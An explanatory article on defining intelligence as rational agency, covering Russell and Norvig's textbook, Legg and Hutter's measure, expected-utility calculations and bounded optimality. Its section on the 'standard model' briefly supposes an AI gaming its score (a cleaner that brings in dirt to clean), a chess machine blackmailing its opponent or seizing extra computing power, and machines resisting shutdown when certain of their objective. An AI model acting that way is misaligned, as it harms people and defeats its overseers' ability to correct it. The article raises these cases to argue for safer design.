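# Defining intelligence as rational agency in AI textbooks and theory

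## What does it mean to define intelligence as rational agency?

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is anything that receives information from an environment and acts on it. A rational agent chooses the action with the best expected result, given what it has perceived and what it knows. The agent definition of intelligence builds on both ideas and describes intelligence as the ability to act in ways that achieve goals. Other definitions emphasize speed of learning, stored knowledge, abstract reasoning or the use of language. Since the 1990s, the agent definition has shaped the leading AI textbook, the best-known formal measure of machine intelligence and the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards.

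Two medical systems illustrate the idea. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports that 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania ran AI software over 494,688 routine chest X-rays between January 2025 and August 2026. The software only flagged images that might show an abnormality. Radiologists then reviewed the images, and doctors arranged the CT scans, biopsies and treatment. The hospitals found 209 previously undiagnosed cancers.

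The other system does more of the doctor's job, though only on simulated patients. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. Their system starts with two or three sentences about a patient. At each turn it can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and releases findings only on request. The system could conceivably be extended to book the treatment as well.

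Reading a chest X-ray takes a person years of training, while ordering a blood test can be routine, so there is a case for calling the labeller more intelligent than the diagnostic system. The agent definition offers another way to compare them: fix a task and a way of scoring the results, then see which system scores better. If the score counts correct labels on chest images, the labeller may well win. If it counts patients correctly diagnosed at a reasonable cost, the labeller fails on its own because it cannot order a scan. Judging intelligence in general requires many such tasks. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives this definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." By that standard, the diagnostic system has the stronger claim within medicine, since it can cope with more kinds of situation, but its score there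 is little evidence of its range outside medicine.

Defining intelligence as rational agency means judging a system by its actions and not by the quality of its thinking. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, hold that thought matters through its effect on action, so two agents with the same effects in the world are equally good. Legg and Hutter give the more practical reason that a system might be highly intelligent without having an objective, but then nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no effect on anything. Actions also let us compare things that work very differently inside, such as a person, a dog and a chatbot.

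### The agent and its environment

An agent and its environment interact in a loop. The environment sends the agent a percept, which is whatever the agent receives at one moment. The agent responds with an action, which may change the environment, and the environment sends the next percept. For a working diagnostic system, the environment would be the patient and the hospital. In the experiment, it is a case file and the model that answers for it. The percepts are answers and test results, and the actions are questions, test orders and the final diagnosis.

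A policy is a rule for choosing an action after each possible history, the full record of percepts and actions so far. Legg and Hutter split each percept into an observation o and a reward r, a number indicating how good the agent's situation is. They write the policy as π and allow it to involve chance, so π(aₖ | o₁r₁a₁ … oₖrₖ) is the probability that the agent takes action aₖ after the history o₁r₁a₁ … oₖrₖ.

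Their example is a game in which the player guesses whether two tossed 50-cent coins will show zero, one or two heads, and wins both coins if correct. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so always guessing one earns 50 cents a round on average, while always guessing two earns 25. A better policy is to use the history and switch to guessing two if two heads keep coming up. If the coins land heads 80 per cent of the time, switching from one to two doubles the average winnings from 32 cents to 64.

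To rank policies, someone has to supply a performance measure, an outside standard for scoring the agent's behaviour. Nori and colleagues use two measures, the share of correct diagnoses and the cost of reaching them. With a simple prompt, OpenAI's language model o3 diagnosed 78.6 per cent of the cases correctly at an average cost of $7,850. When the researchers put the same model inside a program that simulates a panel of doctors and takes the price of each test into account, it reached 79.9 per cent at $2,397. The two are almost equal on accuracy, but the panel is far better when the measure includes cost.

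The performance measure must be chosen carefully. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) imagine a cleaning machine scored by how much dirt it picks up. A clever enough machine would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up again. They also insist that the standard come from outside the agent, because an agent that graded itself could do well by deceiving itself.

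A goal is a crude standard because it only sorts outcomes into achieved and not achieved. Many routes get a taxi to its destination, but some are quicker or safer than others. For such cases, *Intelligent Agents* in the textbook's third edition uses utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is. Utility lets an agent trade speed against safety and choose sensibly when no available action is certain to succeed.

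### A choice with numbers

The rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here the sum runs over the outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o.

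Suppose a system has to decide whether to order a CT scan after a suspicious X-ray. We can take a realistic probability of cancer from Cipriano's figures, in which the hospitals selected 4,288 examinations for follow-up and 209 of them (4.9 per cent) led to a new cancer diagnosis. The utilities in the table are made up, on a scale from 0 to 100. A healthy patient gets 100 without the scan and 98 with it. A patient with cancer gets 60 if the scan catches it and 0 if it is missed. For simplicity, we assume the scan catches every cancer.

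| | New cancer (4.9%) | No new cancer (95.1%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the scan | 60 | 98 | 0.049 × 60 + 0.951 × 98 = 96.1 |
| Do not order it | 0 | 100 | 0.049 × 0 + 0.951 × 100 = 95.1 |

The rational agent orders the scan, even though the patient very probably has no new cancer. With these utilities, scanning is the better choice once the probability of cancer exceeds about 3.2 per cent. For an X-ray that nobody has examined yet, a better estimate of that probability is the rate across the whole study, which found 209 cancers in 494,688 images, or about 0.04 per cent. (The true rate must be somewhat higher, since some cancers will have been missed.) At that probability the scan has an expected utility of 98.0, against almost 100 for doing nothing, so the agent does not order it. The flag on the image is useful because it raises the probability above the 3.2 per cent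 threshold.

The utilities matter just as much. If the value of an unnecessary scan drops from 98 to 96, the four outcomes keep their order from best to worst, but the scan now scores 94.2 and is no longer the best choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where two sets of utilities rank the outcomes identically but lead to opposite decisions. The calculation therefore needs the distances between the outcomes' utilities as well as their order.

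A rational choice can still turn out badly. About 95 in every 100 of these follow-ups find no new cancer, but ordering them was right on the information available. Russell and Norvig describe a pedestrian who crosses a quiet street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off a passing airliner. Crossing was still rational. Crossing a busy road without looking is not, because looking was an available action and would have raised the expected result. Like looking, the CT scan is an action that is valuable for what it reveals. The diagnostic system can choose what it will see next, unlike the labeller, which has to take the images as they come. When early choices affect later ones in this way, the agent has to compare whole sequences of actions. Markov decision processes, the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, extend the expected-value calculation to many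 steps.

### Three uses of the word "agent"

The word "agent" can refer to a way of describing things, part of a definition of intelligence, or a type of system that engineers build. An argument about agents can go wrong if it switches between these uses.

The word "agent" can describe almost anything. Russell and Norvig apply it to a calculator's square-root function and to a clock, which has no percepts and whose action is to move its hands. Poole and Mackworth's examples include worms, thermostats, companies and countries. Russell and Norvig describe the concept as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

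In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) explains when it is useful to treat something as a rational agent. One assumes that it is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This works well on a chess computer, which will not take a knight if it would lose a rook later as a result. The method also correctly predicts that a lectern will stay put, if one assumes that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. But anyone could predict that without treating the lectern as an agent, so the description adds nothing.

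The agent definition makes the stronger claim that a system is intelligent to the degree that its actions achieve goals. It does not specify how the system chooses those actions. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) note that their version puts no restrictions on an agent's internal workings and requires only that it can receive signals, including a reward, and produce output. Even a lookup table could qualify in principle. Russell and Norvig consider a chess player that looks up every move in a table indexed by everything it has perceived so far. The table would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, so nobody could build it, but with the right entries it would play exactly as an ideal agent should.

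An agent architecture, by contrast, is a design in which a system repeatedly observes, chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result. Russell and Norvig give a four-line skeleton of such a program, which updates its memory with the new percept, chooses the best action, records that action in memory and returns it. They reserve the word "architecture" for the machine that runs the program. One can tell whether a system has this design by examining its code and what it is connected to.

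The X-ray labeller easily fits the description because its percept is an image, its action is to output a label, and its goal is a correct label. Russell and Norvig's table of agent types includes a similar program, which categorises satellite images, directly below a medical diagnosis system that asks questions and orders tests and treatments. Yet nobody built the labeller as an agent. It handles one image at a time, its label doesn't affect which image comes next, and under the hospitals' procedure people do all the follow-up. The textbook's third edition calls this kind of task episodic because each decision is independent of the others. Whether such a predictor, a system that only outputs a forecast, label or continuation, can count as intelligent is a separate dispute.

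The same model can work with or without an agent loop. In one configuration, Nori and colleagues' system diagnoses from the opening summary alone. In others, it asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis before committing to one. But having this loop doesn't make a system intelligent. A program that ordered tests at random, read the results and ordered more at random would have an agent architecture, but it would mostly waste money on tests.

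Many intermediate systems lie between a labeller and a full diagnostic agent. Dennett imagines a thermostat that gains the ability to see when occupants are shivering, then some knowledge of geography, then the ability to choose its fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. The plain thermostat could just as well regulate the water level in a tank, so it is rather arbitrary to credit it with beliefs about heat. With each addition, the device suits fewer other jobs, and the description in terms of beliefs and desires becomes harder to replace. The same would happen to an X-ray labeller that gained the ability to order a scan, read it and book an appointment.

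### Whether the definition is good, and whether it steered anyone

Judging whether the agent definition is a good definition of intelligence requires different evidence from judging whether it led researchers to build systems with an agent architecture. A definition can be judged by how well it fits the clear cases, how precise it is and how widely it applies. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) grant that it is difficult to call any one definition objectively correct, though they think some are clearly more concise, precise and general than others. The causal question is historical, and answering it requires evidence about who built what and when, what those people had read, who paid them, and what they would have built otherwise. Other possible explanations are market demand (the revenue or investment that a type of system attracts or promises), the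 priorities of public funders, and the technical usefulness of systems that can act.

Whether the definition is sound and whether it has influenced research are separate questions. Researchers may have ignored a sound definition and built test-ordering systems because hospitals would pay for cheaper diagnosis, or students may have absorbed a flawed one in their first AI course and spent their careers building agents. The commercial success of agents would not settle either question, since a useful product sells whether or not anyone has defined intelligence in terms of goals. Companies also bring systems to market that only label. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared chest X-ray software that detects and locates lung nodules and other abnormalities.

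The causal claim also depends on what "agent" means. If anything that can be described as an agent counts as one, then everything AI researchers have ever built is an agent and the claim is empty. The claim has content only if it is about architecture. The agent definition does give researchers a reason to build systems that act in a loop, because a system that cannot act will score poorly on tasks that require interaction. But a reason has effects only when people act on it, so any influence must have come through people, for instance through the problems that readers of a textbook worked on or the proposals that funders found natural.

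## How did AI textbooks come to be organised around rational agents?

By the mid-1990s, an introductory AI course had to cover search, logic, planning, vision, robotics, language, learning and several other topics that had developed in separate research communities. In *Nilsson's New Synthesis*, Kumar (1998) recalls that Nils Nilsson, a Stanford researcher and textbook author, joked that AI was "twelve topics in search of a subject". Kumar also describes a straw poll of about 80 instructors, who disagreed about the core of such a course. Those preparing students for jobs in industry and the other instructors agreed only on search and knowledge representation. The first group also picked rule-based systems, planning, neural networks and fuzzy logic, while the second wanted logic, game playing, uncertain reasoning, learning and language.

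In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (first edition dated 1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig supplied the missing subject by defining AI as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions. They introduce each topic as something an agent needs. In *A review of Russell and Norvig's new AI text*, Subramanian (1994), who taught AI at Cornell, called the book the first attempt to explain AI's technical results to a broad scientific audience through agents acting in real environments. Subramanian particularly admired the chapter on agents because it explains why researchers built the algorithms they did, which is what most newcomers ask first.

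Teachers could like the book without caring much for its theme. A lecturer at the University of Pittsburgh who had taught from preprints for two years thought it was terrific but spent little class time on agents. To the lecturer, the connection to agents seemed forced for game playing, irrelevant to much of search, and elsewhere too obvious to spend a lecture on. Sales of the book are therefore weak evidence that its theme influenced anyone.

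### Four approaches to AI

In the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (2003) sort eight definitions of the field from other textbooks into a grid, with two in each cell. They divide the definitions by whether they concern thinking or acting, and by whether they measure success against human beings or against an ideal standard, which Russell and Norvig call rationality.

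| | Compared with humans | Compared with an ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Reproduce the steps of human thought | Follow the laws of correct reasoning |
| Acting | Behave so that people cannot tell the machine from a human | Do whatever has the best expected outcome |

Alan Turing's test takes human behaviour as the standard. A machine passes if a person exchanging written messages with it cannot tell whether a human is answering. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to reproduce human thought with their General Problem Solver, and compared the program's reasoning steps with those of people solving the same puzzles. The search for laws of correct reasoning goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms, and by 1965 programs could in principle solve any solvable problem written in logical notation.

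Russell and Norvig object to each of these. They compare the Turing test to early attempts to fly by imitating birds. Engineers succeeded once they stopped imitating birds, and aeronautics textbooks don't make such imitation the field's goal. Modelling human thought requires experiments on real people or animals, so Russell and Norvig leave it to cognitive science. Logic has trouble with informal or uncertain knowledge, and a problem with a few dozen facts can exhaust any computer unless the program has guidance on which steps to try first.

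Some of the definitions don't fit neatly into the grid. Nilsson's 1998 textbook definition is listed under rational action but mentions only intelligent behaviour in artefacts, not goals. Patrick Winston's is listed under rational thinking, although it includes acting alongside perceiving and reasoning. Many authors probably never meant to choose between the two categories.

### The arguments for rational action

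Russell and Norvig organise their textbook around rational agents because they consider rational action more general than correct inference and rationality a clearer standard than human behaviour.

The case for generality rests on situations that logic does not cover. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls back without reasoning about it, and does better than someone who stops to deliberate. At other times no action is provably correct, yet the agent must do something. The CT scan was such a choice, because nobody could deduce from the X-ray whether the patient had cancer, but somebody still had to decide whether to order the scan.

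These examples count against strict deduction, but they count less against the broader view that intelligence is good reasoning, since good reasoning can include probability. A system could work out that the patient has a 4.9 per cent chance of cancer without acting on the result. In the textbook's fourth edition, Russell and Norvig accept that probability fills the gap in logic, but reply that a theory of rational thought still does not generate intelligent behaviour. That is true, but it is an objection only if intelligence requires behaviour, which is the point in dispute.

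The rational-agent approach is also general because its definitions are easy to meet. Almost any correct reasoning can count as rational action if printing the answer is the action and correctness is the score. Even a calculator counts as an agent in the same way, though in the third edition's chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig admit that this hardly helps anyone understand the device. They place AI at what they consider the most interesting end of engineering, where machines have significant computing resources and tasks require nontrivial decisions. That restriction is sensible, but the definition of an agent includes calculators, so the restriction comes from their judgement about what is worth studying.

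The argument about clarity is stronger. Rationality has a definition that applies to any environment, so researchers can prove things about it, whereas human behaviour is the product of a complicated evolutionary history, suits one particular environment and is far from perfect. The third edition describes a cleaning robot in a world of two squares, where it earns a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps. The robot sucks up dirt if its current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. An exercise asks students to prove that no other agent has a higher expected score, and it is hard to imagine a similar proof that a robot cleans like a human.

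But the standard is exact only after someone has chosen the performance measure, and that choice requires the difficult judgements. The same chapter gives the example of two cleaners that achieve the same average cleanliness, one by doing a mediocre job all the time and the other by working energetically between long breaks. Russell and Norvig call the choice between them a deep philosophical question and leave it as an exercise.

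They also concede that perfect rationality is impossible in complicated environments because the computation takes too long, but they keep it as a starting point for analysis. Bounded optimality is one attempt to replace it with a standard that a real machine could meet.

### From reflexes to learning

The 1995 chapter *Intelligent Agents* sets out four designs for an agent program, with an automated taxi as the main example. A simple reflex agent matches its current percept to a rule, such as braking when the car in front is braking. The designer has worked out the right response in advance, so the program never predicts what would happen if it took a different action.

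An agent that responds only to its current percept fails when that percept leaves out something important. A single camera image may not show whether an older car's rear lights have just come on, so a self-driving taxi has to compare it with the previous frame. A driver about to change lanes has to remember the cars last seen in the mirror. The second design therefore keeps a record of the world and updates it using knowledge of how things change by themselves and what the agent's own actions do.

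The two-square world shows how much memory can help. Suppose each move now loses the robot a point. Once both squares are clean, the reflex robot keeps moving between them, earning two points and losing one at every step, so it finishes with about 1,000 points. If it stayed on clean squares, it might never reach the other square, so no fixed response to the current percept works well from every starting position. A robot that remembers it has cleaned both squares can stop and earn nearly 2,000 points.

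A goal-based agent also predicts the results of its possible actions and picks one that leads to its goal. At a junction, the taxi can turn left, turn right or go straight on, and the right choice depends on the destination. The goal-based taxi only needs to be told the destination, whereas the reflex taxi would need new rules for each one. The goal-based taxi also copes better with rain, because once it updates its estimate of how well its brakes work, all the behaviour that depends on braking changes too. Search and planning are the parts of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal.

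A utility-based agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, as in the decision about the CT scan. Russell and Norvig add that any rational agent can be described as having a utility function, even if its code doesn't contain one. An observer may therefore find a utility function useful for describing the two-square robot, even though its program contains only rules.

In the second edition, Russell and Norvig added learning agents to the chapter. A learning agent has one part that chooses actions and another that improves it using feedback from a critic, which compares results with a fixed standard. If the taxi cuts across three lanes and other drivers react angrily, the critic registers a bad result and the learning part adds a rule against doing it again. A further part suggests experiments, such as trying the brakes on different road surfaces. Learning can improve any of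 the other designs, so it isn't really a fifth step in the progression.

A program higher on the ladder is not necessarily more intelligent. When moving carries no penalty, the reflex robot is already rational in its two squares, and memory would not improve its performance. Russell and Norvig say that the right design depends on the percepts, actions, goals and environment. The agent definition makes results the test for all of these programs, and the textbook also teaches students how to build them.

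### Logic, vision and language inside an agent

The textbook uses the wumpus world, a cave laid out as a grid, to show what logic does for an agent. Some squares contain pits, and an agent feels a breeze in any square next to one. (There is also a monster, the wumpus, which the agent can smell from the next square.) Suppose the agent feels no breeze in its starting corner. It can infer that neither neighbouring square has a pit, so it steps to the right. It feels a breeze there, which means there must be a pit either one square further right or diagonally up from the start. It cannot tell which, so it goes back and tries the square above the start. If it feels no breeze there, the diagonal square has no pit, and the pit must be in the square further right.

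Each inference is ordinary deduction. Unlike a student given the premises in a logic textbook and asked for the conclusion, this agent has to decide which conclusions matter for its next step, and it can walk somewhere else to learn another premise.

Russell and Norvig treat the other topics in the same way. In their account, vision is useful because seeing food helps an animal move towards it. Producing comprehensible sentences helps people get by in a complex society, and learning leads to better strategies for dealing with the world. The book presents robotics and vision as ways of achieving goals, not as separate problems. In the preface, they apologise to researchers who may find their subfields harder to recognise as a result.

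The agent theme drew attention to a problem that specialists could overlook. Someone who works only on planning can assume a perfect description of the world, but a planner connected to a camera has to handle uncertainty because sensors make mistakes. Russell and Norvig report that attempts to build complete agents made this point widely known.

The rational-agent theme makes little difference to other material. The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* covers image classification, word embeddings and the transformer, the design behind modern language models. An engineer can use any of these to build a predictor that takes no further action. Russell and Norvig call classification a service to some agent, but the methods are the same whether or not one describes it that way.

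### Where the idea came from

Most of the ideas behind the rational-agent approach are older than AI. Aristotle observed that doctors deliberate about how to heal, not whether to, and described working back from an end to the first step that would lead to it. Russell and Norvig note that Newell and Simon implemented this procedure in their General Problem Solver some 2,300 years later. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld gave a correct formula for choosing an action when several would achieve a goal or none would achieve it completely. Léon Walras, Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed the mathematics of utility. Decision theory combines utility with probability to give the expected-utility rule that rational agents follow.

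For many years, AI researchers made little use of decision theory, partly, according to Russell and Norvig, because making rational decisions seemed so complex. Herbert Simon, who worked in both AI and economics, won a Nobel prize for early work showing that people often settle for an option that is good enough. Interest in probability revived in the 1980s. Judea Pearl's 1988 book gave researchers an efficient way to calculate with Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another.

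The notes to the 1995 *Intelligent Agents* credit two proposals from the 1980s. In 1983, Jon Doyle argued that designing rational agents was the core of AI, and that other topics would split off into new disciplines. In 1988, Eric Horvitz and colleagues suggested basing the field on maximising expected utility. A textbook built around expected utility would probably have been hard to write in 1975, because readers had few practical ways to compute the probabilities.

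Control theory, the mathematics of self-regulating machines, had separately reached a similar position. In 1943 Norbert Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow explained purposive behaviour as the result of a mechanism reducing the difference between the current state and a goal state, as a thermostat does with temperature. Later control theorists sought to design systems that maximise an objective over time, which Russell and Norvig say roughly matches their own view of AI. They attribute the separation of the two fields to differences in the mathematics each used. Control theory relied on calculus and matrix algebra, which suit systems with a fixed set of continuous variables, while the founders of AI turned to logic and computation because they wanted to work on language, vision and planning.

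In *The Knowledge Level* (1982), the AI researcher Allen Newell pointed out that engineers already describe a computer at several levels, from circuits up to programs, and proposed one more level above the program. A description at this level covers a system's goals, its possible actions and what it knows, but not how it stores that knowledge. Behaviour then follows from a principle of rationality: if an agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. For example, if a diagnostic system's goal is a correct diagnosis and it knows that a certain blood test would settle the matter, an observer could predict that it will order the test.

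Newell accepted that such predictions are incomplete. The principle does not determine which action to take when several would work, and a real system may fail to draw the conclusions that its knowledge supports. Expected utility helps choose between actions, but a machine can run out of time to calculate it. Newell's method is similar to Dennett's way of predicting a chess computer. The notes to the 1995 chapter credit Dennett but omit Newell's paper, although Russell and Norvig use the term "knowledge level" in their treatment of logic.

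### Other agent textbooks and the spread of this one

Two more textbooks built on agents appeared in 1998. David Poole, Alan Mackworth and Randy Goebel's *Computational Intelligence* defines its subject as the study of the design of intelligent agents. Nilsson's *Artificial Intelligence: A New Synthesis* begins with agents that only react to stimuli and gradually adds planning, reasoning and communication. As Kumar explains, this order puts familiar topics in unexpected places. Neural networks appear in the third chapter, because a simple network can learn which response to give to a stimulus. Nilsson also kept the book short enough for a fifteen-week semester, whereas Russell and Norvig's second edition has 27 chapters that take about a week each.

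A later book, Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines an agent more broadly. An expert system that only gives advice can be part of an agent if a human supplies its information and carries out the task. On this view, the X-ray software and the radiologists who act on its flags form one agent. The theory can therefore include software that only labels images, but it leaves open how much of the combined agent's intelligence belongs to the software.

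Three teams of authors chose the same theme within a few years, so Russell and Norvig can hardly have been its only source. Their second edition describes a wider "emergence of intelligent agents" and mentions internet software and research projects such as Newell's Soar before it discusses the textbooks.

Their own book spread furthest. By the second edition, more than 600 universities and colleges had adopted the first, in 60 countries according to the publisher's description on InformIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Wikipedia's article on *Artificial Intelligence* cites a list of 1,178 schools as of April 2010, and by 2023 the authors' website listed 1,549. Growth slowed from roughly 80 schools a year to under 30, perhaps because most large departments were already on the list. These adoption figures do not show how many schools still use the book or how many students have read it.

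### The "standard model" and its revision

In the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Russell and Norvig named their approach the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine tries to achieve it. They think this model has been a useful guide to AI research since the field began, but is probably the wrong one in the long run because it assumes that people can state the objective completely and correctly.

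The rules of chess supply the objective, but people have to choose one for a self-driving car. Telling it to reach the destination safely is not enough, because every journey carries some risk and a car that put safety above everything would never set out. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, how much the car may annoy other drivers and how gently it should brake. Even the objective in chess becomes a problem if the machine can reason about the world beyond the board, because it might blackmail its opponent or seize extra computing power to help it win. In a laboratory, researchers can reset the system and correct the objective, but a deployed system may do damage before anyone corrects it.

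Russell and Norvig had already raised this worry in 1995, in a footnote about a cleaning machine that brings in its own dirt, where they warned that "you often get what you ask for". By the third edition of their textbook, a similar example had moved into the main text, and in the fourth the problem became part of the introduction. Meanwhile, AI systems had become more capable and moved out of the laboratory, so mistakes in their objectives could do more harm. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the standard model as increasingly successful and expects it to become progressively untenable in real-world applications.

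The proposed replacement is a machine that pursues human objectives while remaining uncertain about what they are. Suppose the diagnostic system could book an invasive biopsy. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the patient would want one, in which case the biopsy is worth 10 to the patient, and a 30 per cent chance that the patient would much rather avoid it, in which case it is worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0. (All these numbers are made up.)

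- Book it at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- Ask first, and book only if the patient agrees: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The system should ask, provided that asking has little downside and the patient's answer is reliable. If it were certain that the patient wanted the biopsy, both options would score 10 and asking would gain nothing. Similarly, Russell and Norvig show that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. The uncertainty helps only when the machine can learn more. If the system had no way to consult the patient, it would compare 1 with 0 and book the biopsy.

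The machine in this example is still a rational agent. It maximises expected utility, and asking the patient serves the same purpose as looking before crossing a road. But the utilities now belong to the patient, and the machine has to estimate them. Russell and Norvig's revision changes what AI researchers should try to build but keeps the agent definition of intelligence. They write that we do not want machines that are "intelligent in the sense of pursuing their objectives" and should want machines that pursue ours. A machine that skilfully pursues a harmful objective would still count as intelligent by this definition.

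It also leaves much work to be done. People's choices are an imperfect guide to what they want, and Russell and Norvig acknowledge that human preferences may be inconsistent. The fourth edition has new material on unknown preferences and on learning them from behaviour, but they say that almost all of its technical content still reflects the standard model, because almost all AI research does. Pearson dates its Global Edition of *Artificial Intelligence* to July 2024, but this is a version of the fourth edition. No fifth edition seems to have appeared as of December 2026.

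## What counts as rational for a machine with limited computing power?

An agent that maximises expected utility has to calculate which action is best, and this usually takes far too long. In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves at each turn and a game can last 100 turns, so examining every possible line of play to its end would mean checking about 35¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁴, games. A computer that checked a trillion games a second would need about 10¹⁴² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Chess programs beat the best human players by looking some way ahead and estimating how good the resulting positions are.

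Chess is also one of the easier cases. As Russell (2017) notes in *Defining Intelligence*, the board is tiny, the rules are fixed and the players can see everything, which is not true of a road or a hospital. *Computational Intelligence*, an essay by Michael Jordan and Russell (not the textbook of the same name), explains that for most problems of perceiving, learning and deciding, the worst-case computing time probably grows exponentially with the size of the problem. At that rate, a problem of size 100 would take 10 billion years on the fastest computers of the time. Typical cases are easier than the worst case, and experience with similar problems helps, but people still fall far short of perfect rationality.

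The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* credits Herbert Simon with the term "bounded rationality". Simon wanted economists to replace their perfectly rational agent with one that has only the information and computing capacity of a real organism. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian say this work usefully describes how people and firms decide but produced no general account of how to design a limited agent. They compare four standards that such an account could use.

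### Four standards of rationality

Perfect rationality, the textbook's starting point, requires an agent to take the action with the highest expected utility at every instant. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, relies on a similar idealisation. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that it maximises expected reward without taking its own computation into account. A real machine cannot be perfectly rational in this sense, because computation takes time. A chess program that searched every line to the end would eventually find the best move, but it would run out of time under tournament rules.

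Calculative rationality drops the demand for speed and requires only that a program eventually return the action that was best when it began deliberating. Programs can meet this standard, but the answer may come too late to be useful. An essay on Edge gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where the right decision is worthless if it takes more than a few seconds. Russell and Subramanian estimate that a calculatively rational chess program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. AI researchers often wrote a calculatively rational program first and then looked for ways to speed it up. Russell and Subramanian suspect that this is a poor place to start, but admit they cannot prove it.

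The statistician I. J. Good defined metalevel rationality in 1971 as maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. The agent treats each computation as an action that takes time and may improve the final decision. Suppose a chess program rates move A at 0.60 and move B at 0.50, where 1 is a certain win. Another second spent on B has a 20 per cent chance of raising its rating to 0.80 and an 80 per cent chance of lowering it to 0.425. Only the higher rating would make the program switch to B, for a gain of 0.20, so the expected gain from the extra second is 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04. The program should use the second if the delay would lower its winning prospects by less than 0.04. If no result could raise B above 0.60, thinking more about B would waste time.

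Reasoning of this kind about what to compute is called metareasoning. Russell observes that human players seem to look ahead along only a few dozen lines, and don't work out how they would win after a stupid reply that the opponent is unlikely to make. He applied the same principle to game-playing programs and reports very good results.

But metareasoning takes time too, and choosing the best computation is often harder than the original problem. The program could consider whether the metareasoning is worth doing, but then it would have to decide how long to spend on that question, and so on without end. In practice, programmers stop the regress with a simple rule, such as a limit on how far the program looks ahead. Such rules can work well, but metalevel rationality gives no reason to accept a rule that doesn't choose the best computation.

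Bounded optimality, a term that Eric Horvitz was using by 1987, ends the regress by having the designer optimise the complete program, including whatever part of it decides how long to think. The best program includes a little metareasoning if that improves the results by more than the time spent on it worsens them, and uses a crude rule if that does better.

### The best program for a given machine

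Russell and Subramanian define a bounded-optimal program as

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

where "argmax" means the program that makes V largest. The symbols have these meanings:

- M is the machine. It passes percepts to the program, runs it one time step at a time and carries out its actions.
- L_M is the set of programs that M can run. The set is finite because the machine's memory is finite.
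- l is any one of these programs, and l_opt is the best of them. Several may tie.
- E is a class of environments, each with a probability.
- V is the expected utility of running l on M in an environment drawn from E.

To find V, one scores the whole history that the program produces in each environment e, and averages the scores using the probabilities p(e):

V(l, M, E) = Σ p(e) × U(l, M, e)

U is the utility function, which the designer supplies from outside the agent. The formula has no separate term for thinking time because M already accounts for it. The machine can carry out only a limited number of instructions in each time step, and the environment keeps changing while the program deliberates, so a slow program produces a worse history.

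A chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2²⁶ (67,108,864) bits, so it can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of these programs don't play chess. Because there are finitely many, at least one must have the best expected results under tournament conditions, even if none of them is perfectly rational.

Suppose that an automated taxi has three programs for choosing a route, and that every second at the kerb costs 0.05. The quality of a program is the expected utility of its route before subtracting the wait. (The numbers are made up.)

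| Program | Quality | Time | Quality minus cost | Time on a machine ten times faster | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.60 | 1 s | 0.55 | 0.1 s | 0.595 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 3 s | **0.65** | 0.3 s | 0.785 |
| Thorough | 0.95 | 10 s | 0.45 | 1 s | **0.90** |

If these are the only programs available, Medium is bounded-optimal on the slower machine, although Thorough finds better routes. Thorough is bounded-optimal on the faster machine, and it starts to do better than Medium once the machine is about 2.3 times as fast as the original. The roads and the passenger are the same in both cases, so the best program depends on the hardware as well as the task.

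### What Russell and Subramanian proved

Their proofs cover a simple machine that runs a list of decision procedures in order and acts on the best answer it has so far. Each procedure has a fixed running time and a fixed quality, and each decision is independent of the others. If every second of delay reduces the value of the answer by the same amount, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss, as in the taxi example. If there is a known deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time.

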